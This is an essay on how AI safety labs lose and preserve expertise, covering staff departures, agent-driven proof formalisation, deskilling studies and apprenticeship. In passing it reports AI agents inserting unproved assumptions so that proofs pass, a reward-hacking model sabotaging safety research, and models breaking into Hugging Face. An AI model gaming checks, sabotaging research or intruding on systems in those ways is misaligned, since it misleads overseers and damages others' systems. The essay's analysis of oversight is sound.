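More people left that summer. For *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April. He estimated that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work, and that only about 16 were left. The figures come from a single former employee who was critical of the company, but he named well-known researchers who had left, and OpenAI's statement to the magazine did not offer a different number.

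Neither account identifies anything that OpenAI could no longer do after losing almost half of the group within months, though such a loss would be hard on any organisation. Goldman presents the departures mainly as a sign of how seriously the company took long-term risks, which is separate from what it still knew.

Much of the team's knowledge survived. In December 2023 its members published a paper, with code, on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of resigning and said his new team would work on the same problem. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had also worked on alignment, went to Anthropic in August 2024 and left about six months later. Kokotajlo told Goldman that some who stayed at OpenAI had joined other teams where they could do similar work.

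So the field may have lost little, as with many of the scientists who fled Germany, while OpenAI lost more. The unfinished work probably suffered most. A published paper doesn't include the half-tested ideas of 20 people, and once those people were at competing companies, they could no longer discuss their ideas freely with one another.

Confidentiality kept some knowledge at OpenAI even when people left. According to *OpenAI exodus*, Kokotajlo gave up shares worth 85 per cent of his family's net worth to avoid signing a promise not to criticise the company, but a separate confidentiality agreement still bound him. He could say that he had lost confidence in OpenAI, but not describe the internal work that had shaped his opinion. The confidentiality agreement is therefore a more serious obstacle to preserving technical knowledge than the promise not to criticise.

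Researchers who leave a company can also make more of their knowledge public. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for artificial general intelligence, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years, and the company moved his team into other departments. *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI* quotes him explaining that outside the company he would have "more of an ability to publish freely". OpenAI offered to support his new work. If he published work at a non-profit that he could not have published as an employee, his departure may have added to public knowledge while leaving OpenAI without one of the few people who remembered its early years.

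### Reorganisations at OpenAI and Google in 2026

OpenAI reorganised its safety staff several times in 2026, mostly by moving people between teams. In February it closed its mission alignment team. Intelligibberish's *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (2026) describes the team as eliminated 16 months after its creation, but also reports that other groups absorbed it. Despite its name, the team mainly explained OpenAI's mission to staff and the public, so its closure is poor evidence that the company lost technical knowledge.

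Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reports that at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within about a week that same month. One was Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who publicly posted a two-page letter with footnotes. The article covers why they left, but not who took over their projects or how well the handover went.

In July OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one leader, Mia Glaese. Johannes Heidecke, who joined in 2021 and had run safety systems since 2024, left the company, and Saachi Jain took over temporarily. Heidecke's work had covered alignment, the rules used to reward models in training, and tests for dangerous capabilities, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. He had replaced Lilian Weng when she left to help found another company, so safety systems had a new head twice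 in about two years. The July reorganisation was also the second time in that period that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

There is a reasonable case for the merger. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told WIRED that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Researchers had already studied sycophancy when OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, but their work was not part of the launch process. If safety researchers work beside the people who train the models, those people may pick up more of their judgement. But each reorganisation changes who talks to whom, and two in quick succession can break up working relationships before they have produced much.

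OpenAI disputes a report that it disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the company's models broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) repeats the report and includes OpenAI's reply, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

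Both sides describe senior staff in charge of separate subjects, and Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost a job, so the specialists probably kept their skills. The most plausible loss is an overview of how risks combine, since the article argues that "no single team now holds the whole picture". For instance, a model's skill at hacking may make its knowledge of biology more dangerous, and people notice such combinations more easily if they work together every day. But the article infers this loss from the new structure and does not report a risk that anyone missed. Jain could also, in principle, combine the specialists' knowledge herself.

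According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, Google decided to transfer a responsibility team of 90 people from DeepMind to its global affairs department. Critics feared that the team would have less access and independence and would be worse at detecting threats. These were predictions, and the team's members were staying at the company.

Since the 90 people moved together, newcomers among them could still learn from the same colleagues. They might lose everyday contact with the researchers who build the models, however. Team members could still ask for a test result, but would be less likely to hear over lunch that it had looked odd. OpenAI's merger could improve that sort of contact, although it may also make it harder for safety staff to oppose a research leader's plans. The two companies could be compared by how often safety staff learn of a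 problem before a launch, but neither has published such figures.

### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni was more abrupt than any of these reorganisations. The Wall Street Journal reported it on 1 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the newspaper wrote that OpenAI accused the three researchers of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. They published their open letter a week later.

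OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no details of what the researchers had shared.

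The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He was the technical contact for that investigation, so talking to METR was his job. The letter says Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring, had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni thought OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

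Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee whose job is to talk to outsiders can still break a rule about what to tell them. Nobody can tell without knowing what the three shared and what the rules were. Korbak and colleagues say they followed the working norms of the time, and they ask for clearer procedures, which suggests that the norms and the written policies may not have matched.

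The letter gives an unusually good idea of what the three knew. Korbak had helped write OpenAI's safety strategy and investigated why the chain of thought of the company's Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. Wang had co-led the programme for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Balesni had worked on alignment evaluations and the causes of misalignment.

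Korbak's investigation is a good example of work that a lab could partly lose. His colleagues presumably have the code and the conclusions, but they may not have the explanations he considered and rejected, unless he wrote those down or discussed them with somebody who is still there. A researcher who resigns on good terms can spend the last few weeks passing on this knowledge and can answer questions a year later. A sudden dismissal over confidentiality makes both unlikely. This is an inference from how the three left. Neither the researchers nor OpenAI has described any work that stopped because they left.

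Some of what the three knew was already outside the company. Before joining OpenAI, they had helped start a cross-industry position paper on why developers should preserve the ability to monitor chains of thought. METR had published its findings on the Hugging Face incident in late August, a month before the dismissals. A new employer may find it hard to use whatever else the three remember, because sharing it would risk breaching their obligations to OpenAI.

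The larger effect may be on people who stayed. Korbak and colleagues write that the dismissals have made former colleagues "afraid to speak and operate" in ways that had been a normal part of the job. The three have an interest in saying so, and no survey of OpenAI's staff confirms it. But if evaluators at OpenAI now avoid informal conversations with METR or other labs, fewer people are learning from one another, even though only three have left. British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser through similar informal contact, in visits and telephone calls. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company sent its staff an internal memo about the dismissals, so it evidently thought they needed an explanation.

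### David Robinson's resignation

Robinson's resignation became public within days of the dismissals, though reports found no connection between them. He had led transparency work on the safety team, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), and by his own account he led the writing of the safety reports for major launches. He explained his decision in an essay for The Atlantic, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) collects its main passages.

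He criticized OpenAI's safety culture, writing that the company works by trial and error, which guarantees occasional failures, and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He argued that AI companies should instead run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one mistake does not lead to disaster. OpenAI replied that it was improving its security, monitoring and work with outside evaluators, and that it holds models back when necessary.

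One of Robinson's complaints was that OpenAI had never acquired some of the knowledge it needed. He did not claim that it was forgetting what it knew. He wrote that he "never encountered a colleague who had experience making airplanes fly safely" or running reactors without a meltdown. One person's acquaintances are a small sample of a large company. If he is right, this gap would be easier to fix than a lost skill, because OpenAI could hire from other industries, which still have plenty of people with this experience.

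In explaining why he had not stayed to push for a different culture, he also wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes". A team that busy probably also has little time to train newcomers or write down why it does things, which would put knowledge at risk even if nobody resigned.

The reports Robinson worked on are public, so anyone can study them as examples. They are less useful for learning how he and his colleagues decided what to include, which warnings they softened or dropped, and what the product teams objected to. His successor will have to learn that from colleagues or work it out again. Robinson can describe some of it in general terms, as he does in his essay, but confidentiality probably prevents him from describing a particular launch in detail.

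### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University is one of the few institutions that got to write down what a successor should know. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, and it became an early centre for research on the long-term risks of AI. In 2020 the university's Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from raising money or hiring. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

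Anders Sandberg, who had worked at the institute for most of its existence, wrote its final report. It covers the institute's research and working habits, what its staff thought they had done well or badly, and advice for people who want to start something similar. Sandberg writes frankly about the quarrel with the faculty. By one administrator's count, it took 308 emails to make a single small grant available to spend after the funder and the university had both approved it. He also concedes that the institute put too little effort into maintaining good relations with the rest of the university.

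The report gives only one side of that quarrel, but it preserves the kind of knowledge that usually disappears first, such as why a group worked as it did and what it would do differently. The emails would never have appeared in a research paper on AI risk, and they may help the founder of the next institute more than another paper would.

Much of the Future of Humanity Institute's work had already moved elsewhere by the time it closed. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which began there, became independent in 2021. Other researchers took posts at universities, non-profits and AI companies. The institute was academic and published most of its work, so little was kept confidential.

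The clearest loss was a place where newcomers could learn. The institute had trained young researchers by having them work alongside philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists who argued every day. It could not hire new ones after 2020, so this training had largely stopped four years before the official closure. Former members could recreate such a group elsewhere, and some have tried, but nobody has compared the results. Whether they kept the institute's way of thinking or only its topics is therefore a matter of opinion.

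### Changes at government institutes

Governments began setting up AI safety institutes in late 2023, and some soon changed their priorities. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The first director of the American institute left the same month. News outlets reported that cuts at its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, could severely weaken the institute. In June the US government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

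Those who warned of lost expertise inferred it from planned cuts and a change of name. Later evidence is more reassuring, at least for model testing. In September 2025 the American centre published a detailed evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so it still had people who could test a model and interpret the results. The evaluation is little evidence about expertise in subjects the new leadership cared less about. It is also unclear whether Britain's institute lost expertise when it stopped working on bias. If its staff could have resumed the work, the institute had only changed its priorities, but their ability to do so becomes less certain the longer they work on something else.

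Both institutes have left a public record. The British one released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, as open source. Another government could start from the same code, though that government would still need people who can tell when a score is unreliable.

Government testers often leave for the companies they used to test. Wang, who moved from the British institute to OpenAI, could bring her experience of judging models for a government. But testers who have seen one company's unreleased model are usually not allowed to describe it to their next employer.

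## When AI systems do the research and hold the know-how

By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading labs and doing a growing share of their research. Agents, AI systems that work through long tasks on their own, do much of this work. When a researcher leaves, the agents remain, along with records of what they did, which should make knowledge easier to keep. But people who hand their work to agents get less practice, and newcomers may never learn the skill, so a lab could end up with excellent records that nobody there is able to judge.

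### What agents write down

A person who investigates a fault rarely records every explanation they rejected. An AI agent works largely by writing, so its log usually contains its plans, the commands it ran, the results and some of its reasoning. If an agent had carried out Tomek Korbak's investigation into why OpenAI's models had become harder to monitor, the explanations it rejected would probably still have been on file after his dismissal. But the lab would have to keep the logs, and somebody would have to know what to search for. Logs can also be misleading, because a model's written reasoning does not always match what drove its behaviour.

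The clearest results on whether agents can rebuild published research come from mathematics. In *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, the journalist 韩 (2026) describes FormaTheoria, which a team led from Tsinghua University in Beijing built to turn old proofs into code that a computer can check. The system starts from the original papers and books, works out which earlier results each theorem depends on, and passes doubtful cases to a person. Between January and August 2026, it used 15 books and papers to produce about 994,000 lines of code covering four linked theorems. Fifteen people had needed six years to do the same for one of the four, the Feit–Thompson theorem.

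FormaTheoria keeps a record of failed routes so later agents don't repeat them. It also has to spell out conditions that the original authors left unstated because they had mentioned them earlier or expected readers to fill them in. Collins would call this relational tacit knowledge, which experts could put into words but don't. The agents recovered some of it from the text alone.

### Rescuing the classification of finite simple groups

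The four theorems are part of a much larger proof that mathematicians had worried about losing. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification theorem sorts them into 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

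In 2015 perhaps four people alive understood the proof of the Enormous Theorem, according to Scientific American's *Researchers Race to Rescue the Enormous Theorem before Its Giant Proof Vanishes*: Michael Aschbacher, Richard Lyons, Stephen Smith and Ronald Solomon, all aged between 66 and 71. "We could die, or we could retire, or we could forget," Smith said. Even Solomon doubted that anyone had read the whole proof.

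Lyons and Solomon had been working since 1982 on a shorter version, which they expected to fill 3,000 to 4,000 pages. After 33 years they had published six of a planned ten or eleven volumes. They struggled to recruit younger mathematicians, many of whom regarded the problem as solved and wanted to do something new. Any field would find it hard to recruit people to preserve a result already credited to someone else.

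Mathematicians used the theorem all the time, mostly as what Solomon called a "black box", so nobody was going to forget it. But they were in danger of losing the ability to check the proof and repair any mistakes found in it. Remmert and Waldecker, in *Big mathematics*, treat trust and consensus as part of the proof's history, and people can go on trusting a proof after the last person who understands it has died.

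A contributor to the Lean Zulip chat (2024), a forum for users of the proof-checking language Lean, thought the proof was so long that having people translate it would be hopeless, but expected AI to do a decent job of it soon. Two years later, the company Axiom Math translated the proof in 24 days. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how Axiom's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

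The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) gives a more detailed account in *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞*. On 1 October Axiom's staff began turning the literature into a plan with 108 milestones and about 380 tasks. The next day agents started claiming tasks. Some broke theorems into smaller pieces, while others searched for existing results, wrote proofs or reviewed them. The agents could build on existing Lean libraries, including about 1.2 million lines from an earlier project on the same theorem.

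The agents soon began adding unproved assumptions to some of the results they were asked to prove, which made the proofs easier. This problem is familiar to anyone who studies reward hacking. Lean accepted the proofs because they were valid if the assumptions were true. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that rested on such assumptions. Later, on 13 October, dozens of agents wrote code all day and finished only one of the project's intermediate goals. The staff then split the remaining problems into smaller tasks and made the agents explain how the pieces would fit together.

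### The errors that surfaced

Most of the mistakes the agents found in the published proof were minor, such as typographical errors, wrong table entries and missing conditions. Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record that it had to resolve. In one, Aschbacher and Smith had stated in a lemma in their book that two quantities were equal, but an agent found a case in which they were not. Replacing the equation with an inequality corrected the lemma, but a later argument relied on the equation, so the team had to extend another part of the proof to cover the affected cases.

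The most serious error was in John Walter's 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which mathematicians use to work out what kind of group they have from part of its structure. Walter had assumed that applying a certain operation to groups in a particular family would produce only groups in that family. The agents found a counterexample. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the proof was wrong but the theorem was true.

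Axiom consulted Lyons and Solomon, two of the four people whose deaths mathematicians had feared, to find another route. A theory that Solomon had proposed in 1976 supplied the main idea, and the agents then proved a new result that completed the argument. It is hard to say how much the project depended on their help, because the theory was already half a century old, and after the project ended Axiom's mathematicians found a shorter route that did not need the new result. But somebody who knows the field can say where to look, and a team that started in 2046 would probably not have had that advice.

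### Why a proof checker helps so much

A Lean proof is a chain of small steps, each of which must follow from the axioms or from something already proved. A small program called the kernel checks every step, so nobody had to read all 43.1 million lines. The check is the same whether a step came from an expert or from an agent's guess, so many unreliable workers can produce a reliable proof.

People still have to check that the computer has proved the right thing. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the Lean language, illustrates this with a careless version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean would accept the statement as well formed but reject any attempt to prove it.

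The statement of the classification is much harder to read, because it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. When the post appeared in November 2026, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. The best evidence that these definitions are right is that the agents completed the proof. If a definition had left out a group, the statement would have been false and the agents could not have proved it.

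Readers can also misunderstand what someone has checked. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Xena's author looked at the 290 theorems that came with Lean code. In about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said it did, but a reader who saw the code beside the paper might easily have assumed so.

No tool can check a judgement about AI safety the way Lean's kernel checks a proof. Nobody can state "this model will not deceive its users" as precisely as a theorem, and evaluators can test a model in only a small sample of the situations it will meet. A broken safety test may also go unnoticed, whereas Lean rejects a proof that has a gap.

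An agent that reruns a safety evaluation could do something similar to adding an unproved assumption, such as skipping the cases that failed to load and still reporting a score. Axiom's staff could catch the agents' substitutions because the plan specified what each task had to prove, but an evaluator would have to realise that the skipped cases were the important ones.

Some parts of safety research are easier to check automatically, such as whether a program runs or whether a rebuilt experiment gives roughly the published result. Agents could therefore probably repair many of the safety benchmarks that Chu and colleagues could not run, and recover a good deal of the explicit knowledge in old papers. But they could not tell from a matching score whether the original test had measured the right thing.

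A checked proof also doesn't guarantee that people will understand it. After AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in November 2026, Brumfiel (2026) asked whether anyone would ever understand the proof in *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution*. A formal proof can at least stay linked to a version that people can read. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, which covers a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry, uses permanent tags to link each piece of code to the text that mathematicians already know. A safety team could link its evaluation code to the reasons for each test in the same way.

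### Learning to program with an AI assistant

Someone still has to read and understand those reasons. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn less when an AI helps them with unfamiliar work. Working at Anthropic, they recruited 52 programmers, most with at least seven years' experience, and gave them up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. A randomly chosen half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

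Programmers with the assistant scored 50 per cent on average, compared with 67 per cent for those without it, according to Anthropic's summary. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test the skill people most need to check an AI's code. The assistant did not make people measurably faster on average, partly because some spent more than 30 per cent of their time writing questions to it.

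Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of every session and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| How people used the assistant | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 19.5 min | 39% |
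| Started by themselves, then relied on it more and more | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking it to find and fix errors | 31 min | 24% |

These differences are large, but each pattern had only about four people on average, and they chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked good questions may have been better at learning anyway. The randomized comparison between the two groups is stronger evidence.

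The result is still narrow. Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, questioned whether the trial proves that AI makes people "slower and dumber", as many readers took it to. The quiz came straight after the tasks, participants were told to work as fast as they could, and nobody tested them again after months of using the library. The assistant was also a chat window built on a 2024 model. With a modern agent, a programmer can finish a task without reading the code, which could well make the effect larger.

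Later research points in a similar direction. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with simulated AI help available on request, then alone again. People asked for help more often when it was cheaper, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. Again, people who were struggling may have asked more, although the first round gives some idea of their initial skill.

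*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Some users replace practice with AI and others use AI to add to their practice, but their AI-assisted work can look the same. Yao compared the site's records with the entry lists of two international contests that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. The results suggest that the contests' qualifying rounds screened out people who had replaced practice with AI, but not those who had used it to add to their practice. If that is right, a lab can't tell whether newcomers are learning from their AI-assisted work alone, but it could find out by occasionally asking them to work without AI.

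There is little evidence about how using AI affects people's skills over years. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that the biggest datasets on AI use contain millions of observations but do not measure learning, while the experiments that do have at most about a thousand participants.

### Doctors who stop using AI

Shen and Tamkin studied people learning something new. Experienced people may also get out of practice, and the best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI systems can highlight possible polyps (growths that may become cancerous) on the screen.

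*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that doctors lose skill after they start using AI. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, comparing the colonoscopies they did without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centre introduced it. The doctors found an adenoma, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before and 22.4 per cent after. The study was not a randomised trial, so the drop may reflect differences between the patients or other changes over those months.

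*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that did not find this effect. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

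| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors find polyps while they had it. Their detection rate afterwards looked higher than at the start, but the difference disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor did each examination. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the overall rate depended more on the other four, who had found polyps more often from the start. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed.

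This is reassuring, but it does not rule out a loss like the Polish one. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error ranges from a fall to roughly 23 per cent to a rise to about 31 per cent. The two studies also measured slightly different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on some patients when they examined others without it, and may have come to expect its help, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it and had time to readjust. If that explains the different results, people might recover quite quickly from relying on AI once they go back to working alone, but neither study tested this.

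Training with AI may even help. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies. But the study included only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could account for the result.

For AI safety, the programming trial is probably the closer comparison. A polyp detector marks a possible polyp and leaves the doctor to examine it, so the doctor keeps practising. A research agent may run the evaluation, interpret the result and write the report. An evaluator who only approves the report is more like the programmers who had the assistant write everything. Design may make some difference. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that feedback prompting people to reflect on their own thinking reduces how much of it they hand over to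 an assistant.

### Know-how that sits in a model

Suppose a lab's agents become better than its staff at spotting suspicious results. The lab can then copy this skill perfectly by running the same model again, without the loss that Henrich's model assumes when one person learns from another. The skill also doesn't fade with disuse, as long as the lab keeps the weights and can still run them.

The next model, though, will have been through different training. It will have the old model's skill only if that training taught it the skill, or if it can work it out from the instructions and logs it receives. The new model will usually be more capable overall, so a lab could miss a narrow skill that got worse. For example, OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o looked good overall while the model was becoming more sycophantic.

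A lab could test each new model on old cases with known answers, such as transcripts in which an earlier model cheated. But if those cases are public, the new model may have seen them in training and may recognise them without being able to spot a new kind of cheating.

Agreement among a hundred agents that run on one model is also much weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred people who trained separately, because the agents may all miss the same thing. If most safety teams rely on the same two or three models, the field could have fewer independent judges even as the number of agents grows into the thousands, and its effective population, in Henrich's terms, would be small.

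People then have to decide whether the agents' work is any good. A well-written evaluation report, with the right headings and statistical tests, now takes little effort to produce, and it looks the same whether or not the agent behind it asked the right questions. This is the counterfeit understanding that Burja worries about in students, but here the supervisor marking the work may lack the skill to judge it. Mathematicians have a milder version of this problem, since they can at least rely on the proofs. Yates (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*, argues that the volume of AI results means mathematicians must rethink how they decide which questions and answers matter, with people at the centre.

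A further difficulty in AI safety is that an agent may be assessing a model much like itself, and it may not always report honestly. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, a model that had learned to reward hack also sabotaged safety research.

### Whether this matters less as AI improves

An optimist can point to the classification of finite simple groups. In 2015 the mathematicians who understood the proof feared they would die before passing it on, and they planned to preserve it by writing books. Eleven years later, AI agents did the job in less than a month and found mistakes that the experts had missed. If the effort needed to recover lost knowledge keeps falling at anything like this rate, researchers may be wasting their time when they document methods that an agent could reconstruct in an afternoon. And if AI becomes better than people at judging evaluations, human evaluators will no longer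 need that skill, much as few programmers need to write machine code.

This seems largely right for methods, code and published results, where someone can check what the agent has rebuilt. It is less convincing for work that was never recorded, such as some failed experiments, because even a better agent would have nothing to read.

It is weakest for the judgement that people use to decide whether to trust an AI. If a lab relies on a model to assess whether models are safe, it needs another way to check that model's assessments. People who have lost the skill can't provide one, and they may not notice that they have lost it. The dangerous period would be when AI is good enough to take over most of the research but not yet reliable enough to work unsupervised. Weapons designers took five to ten years to train, so a lab that learned during that period that its staff could no longer judge the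 work would probably learn it too late.

A lab could make the problem much smaller by having a few specialists keep this judgement, helped by an older model they have tested for years and by reports into which they have deliberately inserted errors. But inserted errors only test for faults that somebody has already thought of, and an older model may miss a deception that only a more capable one could attempt. The specialists would also need regular practice on real cases, even though giving those cases to an agent would be faster and cheaper.

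## Which preservation measures have evidence behind them

Nuclear operators, weapons laboratories and a Japanese shrine have all spent heavily on protecting skills they rarely use. Hardly any have checked whether the skills would have disappeared without that effort. As a result, there is much more evidence about whether people used preservation measures than about whether the measures worked.

### Apprenticeship with overlapping cohorts

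Newcomers who work beside experienced people can learn skills that nobody has written down and later teach them to the next group. Of the preservation measures, this one has the best evidence, because researchers have compared learners with and without good teachers. Students tied complex knots much better with a teacher, and German mathematics students had worse careers after the Nazis dismissed their professors.

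The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), an electricity company owned by the US government, used apprenticeship to prepare for a wave of retirements. CNN Money (2006) describes a 26-year-old engineer who looked after the transformers that connect a nuclear plant to the grid. He had learned the job largely by spending several months beside a man with 33 years' experience. TVA could arrange this because retirement usually comes with some warning. AI safety researchers can leave with only weeks of warning, so a lab would have to pair newcomers with experienced researchers as soon as they arrive.

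Thorough training takes a lot of time. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes its three-year course in weapons science, in which 10 to 15 employees study for up to 20 hours a week, or up to about 3,000 hours each, not counting their teachers' time. The course is only part of the five to ten years that weapons designers need to train.

AI safety fellowships are much shorter. MATS lasts about three months, though some participants stay longer. In 2024 it surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts. Fewer than half replied, and nearly four in five of those who did said they were doing alignment research. People who had left the field may have been less likely to reply, and MATS picks applicants who were probably heading for such work anyway. The survey also doesn't measure whether alumni acquired their mentors' judgement. A fairer test would compare alumni with applicants who narrowly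 missed a place, as Ganguli did with Soviet scientists who applied for grants.

An experienced evaluator in a lab who gave half a day a week to each of two newcomers would spend a fifth of their working time teaching. The previous year's newcomers could teach the routine steps, leaving the expert free to discuss doubtful results.

### Regular practice and the Ise shrine

Practice keeps skills from being lost through disuse. A well-known example is Ise Jingū in Japan, where craftsmen rebuild the shrine about every 20 years. The first recorded rebuilding was in 690, and the current one, the 63rd, will end in 2033. According to The Independent, it takes nine years and covers 125 buildings and more than 1,500 garments and ritual objects.

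The Japanese government's *Ise Jingu* (MLIT) and Japan House London's *Shikinen Sengū and the Okihiki Festival* (2026) both credit the shrine's 20-year rebuilding cycle with helping to pass on ancient building techniques. But Premium Japan's *Ise Shrine February* (2025) notes that nobody agrees on why the interval is 20 years. One theory is that it was chosen for training carpenters, while others are that plain wood and thatch last about that long or that the number came from an old law on storing grain.

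The chain of builders also has a large gap. Sixty-two intervals of 20 years add up to 1,240 years, but 690 and 2033 are 1,343 years apart, mostly because civil wars in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries stopped the rebuilding for more than a hundred years. No carpenter could have worked both before and after that gap, so people must have kept the skills alive on other buildings or worked them out again. No building from 690 survives to show how much the techniques have changed.

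Ise is better evidence that an institution can plan far ahead. About ninety years ago the shrine began a 200-year project to grow its own cypress timber. But one rebuilding every 20 years cannot support a whole trade. Ziegler (2026), in *Traditionsreiche Tempelrestaurierung in Japan verliert weiteren spezialisierten Handwerksbetrieb*, reports that Bansho Inoue, a builder that specialised in temples, shrines and historic buildings, has become insolvent.

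Restarting can be slow even when an organisation has kept its staff and equipment. In September 2025 scientists at Los Alamos used a proton beam to film plutonium in motion, which their facility had not done since 2007. One of the two lead scientists had been working on the new series since 2016. Much of that time must have gone into designing and building the experiment, so lost practice delayed the work by nine years at most.

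How often AI safety teams rehearse should depend on how quickly people leave. Suppose three people can run a difficult sabotage investigation and each has a 20 per cent chance of leaving in any year. The chance that all three have gone is under 1 per cent after one year, about 5 per cent after two and 30 per cent after five. It would be higher if a reorganisation moved all three at once. Rehearsing every year therefore looks sensible, while waiting five years looks risky.

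Labs already know how to build such exercises. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not. Anthropic wanted to test auditing methods, but a lab that repeated the exercise each year with a new objective would also learn whether its staff were getting worse at auditing. The lab would have to pay for the extra training and take evaluators off their work on real models for a few days.

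### Archives that people can search

An archive can keep records available after staff leave or a site closes. The classified library at Los Alamos holds tens of millions of items, and the lab still uses production records from Rocky Flats, a closed plutonium factory, to plan its own production of weapon cores.

But people can forget that a document exists. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2021) mentions that staff had only recently rediscovered a manual for assembling the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. The manager of Terrier, the laboratory's new search tool, calculated that one person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue and index the laboratory's documents. AI now reads the scans, summarises them and extracts keywords, and staff can search more than two million documents. Terrier answers questions with passages from the documents, so readers can check them.

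Over eight years, the laboratory has also recorded more than 100 videos of experienced employees, and it has organised the reading for people who join its new warhead programme. It estimates this saves each of them 55 hours of searching. These figures come from its own magazine, and nobody has published a count of the mistakes the archive prevented.

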